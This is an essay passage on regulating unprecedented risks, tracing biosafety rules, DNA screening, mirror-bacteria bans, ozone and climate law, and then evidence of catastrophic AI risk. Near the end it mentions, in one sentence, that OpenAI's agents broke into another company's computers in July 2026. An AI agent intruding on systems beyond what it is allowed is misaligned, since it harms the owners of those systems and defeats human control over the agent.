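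NIH also tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. Its researchers reported in 1979 that the bacteria hardly ever caused infection. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that the experiments had not covered all the risks. NIH had already begun to relax the guidelines, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions.

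Supporters of early rules cite Asilomar because scientists acted before anyone was hurt, let most of the work continue and relaxed the rules as they learned more. Opponents cite it because the feared harm never appeared. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the alarm as a mistake that had delayed useful research. The absence of harm doesn't show which side is right, because it would look the same whether the danger was imaginary or the precautions worked. The mouse experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that the first rules were stricter than necessary, at least for the laboratory strain.

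NIH could loosen its guidelines by itself, several times in a few years. Congress would have had to amend a statute to do the same, unless the statute let an agency adjust the details. But the guidelines never bound private companies. The Asilomar organizers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, so the episode is a precedent for preventing accidents by well-meaning researchers and offers little guidance on stopping attackers.

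NIH is now replacing the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes extending them to all biological hazards and cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

### Controls on dangerous agents

Congress passed laws on dangerous microbes after real crimes. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. That spring, a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required health officials to list the most dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents, and to regulate their shipment. A laboratory that already had a listed agent but never shipped it did not have to register.

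In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, killing five people and sickening 17. Congress responded with a 2002 law that required laboratories to register any select agents they held and to report thefts, losses and releases. The law also required the FBI to check everyone with access to the agents.

Neither crime was a catastrophe, since Harris hurt nobody and the anthrax letters killed far fewer than 50 people. Legislators inferred from these precursor events that a much larger attack was possible. They could reasonably conclude that an attacker could obtain a pathogen, since Harris had shown how easily a stranger could buy plague. The inference that an attacker could cause mass casualties was weaker, because that takes much more than a sample.

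In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the 2001 letters. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Research Council panel said that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. A check aimed at criminals and foreign suspects would probably not have stopped a trusted government scientist. In 2010 President Obama ordered a stricter tier of rules for the most dangerous agents, and laboratories holding them now have to keep assessing whether their staff are suitable.

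Researchers complained that the rules would drive people out of the field. A 2010 study by Beatriz Dias and colleagues found that more scientists were publishing on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, but that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much as before. Federal funding for biodefense also grew enormously, so the rules may account for only part of the higher cost. The number of attacks the rules prevented is unknown.

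### Experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous

In late 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the teams to withhold details. It reversed its position in March 2012, after the teams revised their papers. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

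In October 2014, the government paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals. Several laboratory accidents had come to light that summer. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have been exposed to live anthrax, the CDC had accidentally shipped samples contaminated with H5N1, and NIH had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these involved the disputed experiments, and nobody fell ill, but they mattered because they showed that even the best-funded laboratories made mistakes.

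That year, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from the accident reports that the 2002 law required. Four people had caught infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work at the second-highest level of containment, a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby combined this rate with a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infected worker would start a wide outbreak. They estimated that a laboratory working on such a flu virus had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic in a given year, with an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

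Fouchier replied that these rates ignored the special precautions at the Rotterdam laboratory. After allowing for each precaution, he concluded that an accident leading to onward spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, although experts on both sides multiplied the same kinds of numbers. Fouchier's figure is hard to believe, because a careless or untruthful worker could defeat several precautions at once. But the higher estimate was based on accident rates from laboratories that may have been less careful.

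NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of experiments that alter viruses. For their 2016 report, the analysts modeled laboratory accidents and the epidemics that might follow. They had too little data on human error to trust an estimate of the absolute probability of an accident, so they compared each altered virus with its natural relative. Most kinds of alteration added little risk, but a few could make an escape much deadlier. For theft and sabotage, they asked how often such acts would have to occur to be as dangerous as accidents, a form of break-even analysis.

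The company described the benefits mostly in words, drawing on interviews and published research. Some of the work seemed to help with vaccines and with judging which wild viruses to watch, though other methods could provide some of the same benefits. Because the risks were given in relative numbers and the benefits in prose, nobody could subtract one from the other. The assessment was still useful because it showed which experiments deserved attention. The advisory board recommended extra review for a small subset of experiments, and in December 2017 the government ended the pause and adopted such a review.

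The health department reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not explained when a dangerous enhancement was "reasonably anticipated", the standard that triggered review. A broader policy issued in May 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump ordered officials to replace it the day before.

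By then Covid-19 had killed millions, and nobody had established where the virus came from. The order relied on the theory that it had escaped from a laboratory, which Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* called unsupported. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) also asserted that researchers had used subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight, an argument that didn't depend on Covid's origin.

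### What replaced the 2024 policy

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. Earlier policies mostly added review, but this one bans federal funding for a class of experiments. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that it also drops the old list of regulated pathogens in favor of judging the possible consequences of the research.

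The ban covers work that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread or resist treatment, if the result could do serious harm to society. Work that might be covered needs a review by a new independent body, which should answer within 90 days. Applicants must attest in writing that they have checked whether their project might be covered, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher or institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years for a violation.

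Under the policy, research has dangerous potential if scientists with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be highly confident, but the definition excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This standard is easier to apply than a probability estimate, and it guards against far-fetched objections. It also makes likelihood a separate requirement, whereas the court in *Ethyl* let a severe harm make up for a low probability. Research with a very small chance of causing a pandemic could therefore escape review even if the expected toll was large.

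Scientists disagree about the resulting policy. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, said it could be both too lax and too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Acting under a broad definition has held up research. About 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and around half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

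The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and the government says that extending it to such research would need further action by Congress. It also doesn't cover most purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, although the White House is to convene a group to monitor developments in AI.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Screening these orders means checking whether the sequence comes from something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. No one is known to have carried out an attack with DNA bought this way. The case for screening grew out of demonstrations that a step toward such an attack was possible.

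In 2002 researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and private companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the steps that followed as reactive. Scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. In 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly checking the buyer. Suppliers then agreed on common screening practices, and in 2010 the health department issued voluntary guidance.

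Voluntary screening left gaps. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. The test was better evidence than an expert's opinion that screening was weak, because it measured how often the safeguard failed, though it did not measure how many buyers had bad intentions.

In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. The 2025 order suspended that scheme too, and a replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026. Once it takes full effect in October 2027, federally funded scientists will have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more DNA units with verified software, check customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees.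 What about everyone else?*, an article by two staff members of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

According to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who has pressed for screening, welcomed the policy but said that determined buyers could still get around the length threshold. Gronvall pointed out that many older machines are already in use and that screening does not address other ways to obtain dangerous microbes. The main gap is private buyers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

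Only Congress can easily close that gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls it the first bipartisan attempt to require private-sector screening. A House bill followed in August, but neither has become law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In the letter, as quoted by Ossoff (2026), they warned that the "knowledge barriers" that have kept bad actors from biological weapons may erode, a claim about AI that needs its own evidence.

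Industry support is unusual and makes legislation easier to pass. It is also partly self-interested, since manufacturers that already screen would no longer compete with cheaper ones that don't, and another industry would guard against misuse of AI companies' products.

Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since October 2024. The European Commission proposed a binding rule in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

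The European proposal has prompted one of the most complete cost-benefit analyses of a rule against an unprecedented harm, RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which compares three options with current practice over ten years. Its central input is a panel's forecast that, with current AI, the yearly chance of a biological event about as harmful as Covid-19 is 1.5 percent. The model starts at 1 percent in 2027 and raises the figure as the market for synthetic DNA grows. It then estimates how many such events would start with an order in the EU and how many of those a rule would stop. The team ran the model 1,000 times, drawing new values for more than 200 uncertain inputs each time.

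| Option | Average yearly cost | Average yearly benefit | Average net benefit | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | 1% |
| Condition of EU research funding | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | 6% |
| Binding rule for the whole market | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | 35% |

RAND's summary puts the binding rule's average net benefit at €4.6 billion a year, but its detailed results show that figure only for 2036. About 7 percent of the simulations produced a net loss. The binding rule does far better than the others because it makes it harder for attackers to find a supplier that doesn't screen. RAND still expects most attacks to get through, largely by way of foreign suppliers.

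The result depends on the forecast, but the binding rule's estimated benefits are about six times its costs, so it would still roughly pay for itself if every risk were five times smaller. Someone who thinks the risks are fifty times smaller should reject the rule. RAND funded the work partly with a gift from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, but it describes the model in enough detail for a skeptic to substitute another forecast and see how the result changes.

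### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and scientists who have studied the question think making one would take at least a decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should try to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely miss mirror bacteria. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect them either. If mirror bacteria also found enough food, they might spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists asked funders not to support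 the work unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Several of them had once hoped to build such cells, which gave them less reason to exaggerate the danger.

Researchers have tested some parts of the claim about mirror life. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist digestion and tend to provoke weak immune reactions. The weakest step is the inference from separate molecules to a whole organism living in the wild, which nobody can test directly without making the organism they fear. Critics such as the biochemist Andrew Ellington thought it was too early to restrict research over such a distant danger. Others worried that a ban could extend to mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

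Nineteen months later, the July 2026 policy classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that the US government will not fund. No precursor event had occurred, and no government had passed a law against such work. Officials were probably willing to act anyway because the ban disrupted little research. The work was years from success, few laboratories had pursued it, and the policy mentions only organisms, so work on mirror molecules can continue. The same argument would have faced much more resistance if thousands of companies had already been selling the technology.

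The policy requires a review at least every four years, when officials can consider new evidence about mirror organisms. Private laboratories, and laboratories in countries without a similar rule, are still free to try to build one.

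## How did ozone and climate law act before the damage was certain?

The chemists who warned about the ozone layer could test far more of their theory than the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, but governments acted before the chemists had finished testing it.

The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometers up, and absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would thin it. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the chemicals would therefore drift upward intact until strong ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

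Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and goes on to destroy more ozone. When they published, nobody had measured any loss.

### From spray cans to a treaty

Spray cans took 56 percent of the main CFCs that US factories made in 1974. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis: Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1988) reports that many consumers gave them up after seeing news reports, and that makers of pump sprays advertised their products as CFC-free. Rabin's *Ozone Depletion Revisited* recounts that the government relied heavily on the National Academy of Sciences to check the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. The Academy issued its first reports in 1976 and 1977, and in 1978 EPA and the Food and Drug Administration banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. The ban was cheap because substitutes were on the shelves and sales were already falling, so it shows little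 about how much cost a government will accept based on a theory.

Congress had meanwhile given EPA a broader power in the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. EPA had to propose rules for anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if the effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. The rules had to take account of feasibility and cost. Congress used similar words elsewhere in the Act, adopting the approach of the 1976 *Ethyl* decision.

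EPA then issued no further CFC limits for a decade. It announced in 1980 that it was considering them, but the Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. The statute allowed EPA to act on a forecast, but officials still had to judge that the danger was real, and they set a timetable only after the Natural Resources Defense Council sued.

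In March 1985 about 20 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which mainly committed its members to research, monitoring and sharing data but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. Other instruments confirmed losses of up to 50 percent, which no model had predicted.

Some scientists blamed chlorine for the Antarctic ozone loss, and others blamed shifting air currents or changes in the sun. EPA's 1987 risk assessment concluded that there was too little data to choose between the explanations, and that the Antarctic findings needed more analysis before officials used them to make policy. It also reported that ground stations had found no statistically significant change in total ozone between 1970 and 1983.

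On September 16, 1987, while the damage was still uncertain, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze CFC use at 1986 levels in 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of those levels in 1993 and 50 percent by 1998. They also agreed to freeze the use of halons, firefighting chemicals that release bromine.

Strong evidence of the cause came six months later, on March 15, 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, clearly linked CFCs to the Antarctic losses. The panel also reported larger global losses than expected. The US Senate had approved the treaty the day before. Within two weeks Du Pont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. The next year UNEP (1989), the UN's environment agency, estimated that ozone had declined 3 to 5 percent since 1969 over part of the northern hemisphere.

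The Antarctic ozone hole was a precursor event with no known victims, and in 1987 scientists had not yet agreed on its cause. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol set their limits that year using models that had failed to predict the hole. It probably still helped them reach agreement, because it made the ozone loss forecast for the next century look like something already under way.

### What the CFC rule was worth

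The Reagan administration argued over the costs and benefits before the treaty meeting. In May 1987, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) began with the aim of finding a policy whose benefits outweighed its costs, and called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous". Five days earlier, Thomas Moore of the White House Council of Economic Advisers had estimated in *Ozone Background Paper* (1987) that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. He put the benefit at about $1.3 trillion and the cost at no more than $13 billion.

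EPA's final analysis came out in August 1988 and compared several options with having no controls. These are its main results for the United States through 2075, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| Option | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 |
| Freeze, then a 20% cut | 3,396 | 12 |
| Freeze, then a 50% cut | 3,488 | 13 |
| 50% cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons (close to the Montreal terms) | 3,575 | 21 |
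| The same, but only the United States takes part | 1,373 | 21 |

Almost all of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. EPA expected 3.7 million extra American deaths among people born before 2075 if nobody controlled CFCs, and it valued each at $3 million. The freeze alone provided 93 percent of the benefits of the Montreal terms for a third of the cost. If the United States had acted alone, it would have paid the same and kept only 38 percent of the benefit.

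The result depended on several assumptions:

- CFC use would keep growing until 2050, and half the world's ozone would be gone by 2100.
- Many other countries would join and comply.
- Companies would adopt substitutes quickly.
- Analysts should discount future benefits at 2 percent a year.

The discount rate mattered most, because many of the avoided deaths would have occurred generations later. When EPA repeated the calculation at 6 percent, the avoided cancer deaths alone were still worth about 12 times the cost.

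EPA did not estimate the probability that the theory was wrong, but a break-even calculation shows how likely the forecast had to be for the rule to be worth adopting. In the main estimate, benefits were about 170 times costs, so the forecast needed at least a 1-in-170 chance of being right. At the 6 percent discount rate, it needed about a 1-in-12 chance. By 1988 few atmospheric scientists would have put the chance below that, so uncertainty about the theory could hardly change the decision.

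*EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues that the agency's estimates for later ozone rules, which ran from $8 trillion to $32 trillion, were too high and that the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light has not appeared. This is fair criticism of a precise dollar figure, but countries phased out the ozone-depleting chemicals, and a successful treaty would also have prevented the rise. In 2009, NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC use had kept growing by 3 percent a year, and it lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

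EPA's analysts had a large advantage over anyone assessing a frontier AI law, because they could estimate how much harm ozone loss would do, whereas nobody has measured how deaths rise with the capability of an AI model. Ozone loss on this scale was unprecedented, but skin cancer was common, with more than 500,000 new American cases a year. Doctors could compare cancer rates in sunny and cloudy places and estimate that a 1 percent rise in the relevant ultraviolet light would increase cases of the common skin cancers by 1 to 3 percent. The analysts applied that estimate to a forecast of ozone loss.

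### A treaty that could tighten itself

The Montreal terms were not enough to solve the problem. EPA's risk assessment found that global emissions of the main CFCs would have to fall by about 85 percent to hold their concentrations steady, so the chemicals would keep building up under the treaty's 50 percent cut. Signing was still reasonable because the treaty included a way to change the required cuts.

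Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires members to reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Article 2 lets members speed up cuts to a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they cannot agree unanimously, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

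Members could also loosen the rules. The step from a 20 percent cut to a 50 percent cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the voting members, representing two-thirds of CFC use, decided otherwise. In the arrangement Moore's paper described, the second cut would have waited for a further review, so opponents could have blocked it by prolonging the scientific argument. Under the treaty they had to win a vote to stop the cut, and it would go ahead if members were deadlocked.

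The members agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996 for developed countries. Developing countries got more time and a fund to help them pay for substitutes.

### Article 3.3 and the climate convention

Diplomats used the Vienna Convention as a model for the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which also began with general commitments and reporting. Governments agreed to the climate convention before anyone had shown that people had changed the climate. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported that scientists were unlikely to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more.

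Under Article 3.3 of the UN climate convention, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty "should not be used as a reason for postponing" precautionary measures. The article calls for cost-effective measures but gives no guidance on how much to do. The United States pressed for soft wording, which is why countries "should" take precautions but are not required to.

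The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding national limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has members submit new targets every five years, but each country chooses its own, so a review can show that the total is inadequate without making anyone do more. Governments needed much more persuading to accept binding cuts in fossil fuels than in CFCs, because much of the economy depended on fossil fuels, while a few companies made most of the CFCs and substitutes were affordable.

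### The endangerment finding and its repeal

In the United States, environmental groups asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles under the Clean Air Act. Section 202(a) of the act requires EPA to regulate pollutants from new vehicles if, in its judgment, they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA refused the request in 2003, partly because it considered the science uncertain.

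In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that EPA could not refuse to decide whether they were dangerous just because it preferred other policies. Uncertainty would excuse EPA only if it was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment". EPA could still conclude that there was no danger, but it had to look at the evidence and give reasons. This is a useful model for a law on AI because it makes inaction a decision that courts can review.

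The ruling led directly to EPA's endangerment finding of December 2009, as Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains. EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endangered health and welfare, relying mainly on large published reviews of the science. Industry groups and some states objected that EPA had not named the temperature or concentration at which the danger began. The D.C. Circuit rejected that objection in 2012, holding that the Act did not require a number.

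On February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) presents the change as "the best reading" of section 202(a). Loyola University Chicago's *Environmental Groups Challenge EPA's Rescission of Greenhouse Gas Regulations* describes EPA's two main legal arguments. EPA argues that the Act covers only local and regional pollutants that harm people directly. It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it does something new of great economic or political significance.

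*Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, argues that there is a conflict with *Massachusetts v. EPA* and notes that Congress has built on EPA's authority without rejecting it. EPA also concluded that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile. According to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, challengers object that the agency based this conclusion on modeling the public had no chance to examine.

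Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day EPA published the repeal. On October 5, 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the repeal while the case proceeds (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, 2026). It also refused to pause the case and asked the parties to propose a briefing format within 30 days. The challenges were still undecided on November 19 (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026). The vehicle standards are therefore gone for now, and Harvard EELP expects EPA to treat similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities the same way.

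The evidence of warming was much stronger in 2026 than in 2009, but the finding was still undone because it depended on a disputed reading of a few words in the statute. A frontier AI law that named the harms it covered would be harder to undo in this way. Opponents could also argue again that acting alone is futile, since any one state or country hosts only some of the world's AI developers. EPA answered this argument better in its ozone analysis, by calculating how much benefit would remain if the United States acted alone.

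### Pricing a catastrophe by the ton

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 set a legally binding target for 2050. The version of the government's impact assessment that accompanied the bill put the costs as high as £205 billion and the benefits no higher than £110 billion, as the Conservative MP Peter Lilley pointed out in Parliament. The House of Commons passed the bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

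After the Act passed, the government published a new assessment with costs of up to about £400 billion and benefits of up to about £1 trillion. Ministers had raised the target from a 60 percent cut in emissions to 80 percent, but that one-third increase cannot by itself explain a ninefold rise in the highest benefit estimate. Most of the rise must have come from changes in how officials valued the damage. Officials also conceded that the economic case for Britain to act alone would be weak. MPs had probably voted for the Act for the sake of leadership and insurance, and the assessment had little effect on them.

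Both assessments needed a price for emissions, and the standard one is the social cost of carbon, the damage that one extra ton of carbon dioxide does over its lifetime:

social cost of carbon = present value of future damage with the extra ton − present value of future damage without it

US agencies began to calculate the social cost of carbon systematically after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that NHTSA could not leave it out of a fuel economy rule. The agency had argued that the value was too uncertain to use. The court replied that estimates varied but the value was certainly not zero. The ruling rejected counting a rule's costs while leaving out benefits that are hard to estimate.

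An interagency group ran three economic models 10,000 times each for every scenario, drawing a new value for climate sensitivity each time. In 2010 it published four estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted that year. Three were averages of $5, $21 and $35, at discount rates of 5, 3 and 2.5 percent. The fourth, $65, was the 95th percentile at 3 percent, and the group included it to represent the chance of much worse damage than expected. A rule that avoided a million tons was worth $21 million at the central estimate and $65 million at the highest.

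The models treated catastrophe crudely. One gave warming above a threshold some chance of causing a sudden large loss, another included an average loss based on a survey of experts, and the third had no separate catastrophe. Pindyck, who also criticized the dismal theorem, argued that the price depends mainly on the chance of disaster, which the models provide almost no information about. He proposed asking experts directly for the probability of an extreme loss and the emission cuts needed to prevent it. The fat tail is then a stated opinion that others can dispute, rather than an assumption within an equation.

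In 2023 EPA raised its central estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 to $190, largely by using better damage data and a 2 percent discount rate. President Trump disbanded the interagency group in January 2025, and OMB then told agencies to stop using such estimates unless a statute plainly required them. The figure gives a law weak support on its own, since within 15 years it rose from $21 to $190 and was then largely abandoned.

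Engineers can count tons of carbon, and every ton does the same damage wherever it comes from. Regulators have no comparable unit of AI risk, since two models trained with equal computing power may differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

### A duty to prevent harm

International law has moved toward a general duty to prevent harm. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. It held that customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires each state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate.

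Due diligence is a duty to make a serious effort, so a state can meet it even if harm occurs. The Court held that the standard is stringent in this case. It expects states to assess risks, use the available science and regulate private companies, without delaying prevention because the science is uncertain. How serious a risk is depends on its likelihood and severity, much as in *Ethyl*.

The opinion is not binding, and the judges wrote it when warming was already doing damage and the evidence was overwhelming, so they did not have to decide how much evidence triggers the duty for a harm that has never occurred. An advocate could argue that a government that ignores credible warnings about AI breaches the same duty, because a pandemic or a cyberattack would cross borders. That argument would extend an environmental principle to a new field, and no court has accepted it.

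### Adaptive regulation

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has long argued for rules that officials expect to change. In *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener define adaptive regulation as a process that allows learning and policy changes over time, "informed by data collection and analysis". In planned adaptive regulation, the original rule includes the data collection and the review dates.

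*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) extends this argument from climate to AI. It starts from four features common to many new technologies: regulators know little at first, the technology keeps changing, some outcomes could be extremely good or bad, and people react to the rules. The paper recommends adaptive regulation as the default because of the first two features. It advises officials to specify extreme outcomes in advance and use scenarios to plan for them, since they cannot learn about a catastrophe by waiting for one.

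The paper also warns that companies may get around a rule, or that it may provoke a backlash. The CFC rules had this problem. EPA planned to give existing producers quotas, which would let them charge more for a scarcer product and gain up to $7.3 billion through 2000. Producers could then profit by delaying substitutes. On pessimistic assumptions, a two-year delay would have raised their gains by more than $10 billion, so EPA's analysts considered adding a fee to remove the incentive. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce those as well.

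Much of Wiener's case depends on regulators getting better information in time to use it. The 2026 repeal of the endangerment finding would not count as adaptive under the definition he and Bennear use, because it was based on a reading of the statute, not new climate data. Review clauses can also become promises to act later that nobody keeps. The Montreal Protocol guarded against this by scheduling the next cut in advance.

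### Testing the theory and watching for the signal

Chemists could test each step of the ozone theory separately. In the laboratory, they measured how fast chlorine reacts with ozone, and within about a year of the 1974 paper, researchers using balloons had found CFCs in the stratosphere. In August and September 1987, as diplomats prepared to meet in Montreal, research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the Antarctic hole. Scientists found from the flight measurements that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose steeply where ozone fell. This was strong evidence against explanations that relied on air currents alone, and it went into the panel's report the following March.

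British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since the 1950s with no particular reason to expect a collapse, and this long record let them recognize one. Climate scientists benefited in the same way from the carbon dioxide measurements that Charles Keeling began in Hawaii in 1958. Both programs started before anyone had made a case for regulation, and neither would have met a requirement to prove harm.

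Lawmakers could wait for some of the science on ozone because the damage built up slowly between reviews. Sixteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the London agreement to end CFC production. A review every four years suited chemicals that stay in the air for decades, but AI developers can release several generations of models in that time, and an attack with a pathogen could kill most of its victims before any review began.

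## What evidence of catastrophic AI risk do lawmakers have now?

AI policy has no equivalent of the long ozone record, but it has something like the expert panels that advise the ozone treaty's members. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published on February 3, 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report reviews the science and makes no policy recommendations.

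In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of findings on risk for the think tank BISI, Fattahi (2026) reports that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities. It also finds that 23 percent of high-performing AI tools for biology have potential for misuse. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, have reached the top 5 percent in cybersecurity competitions.

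These findings mostly concern what AI systems can do. Estimating a law's benefit also requires knowing how likely the systems, or people using them, are to cause a catastrophe, and there is much less scientific evidence about that. The findings also predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

### Can AI turn novices into virologists?

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about fixing laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. The test did not measure how well o3 could help a beginner at a laboratory bench. Researchers measure that help, called uplift, with uplift trials, which compare the results of volunteers who use an AI model with those of volunteers who use only ordinary sources.

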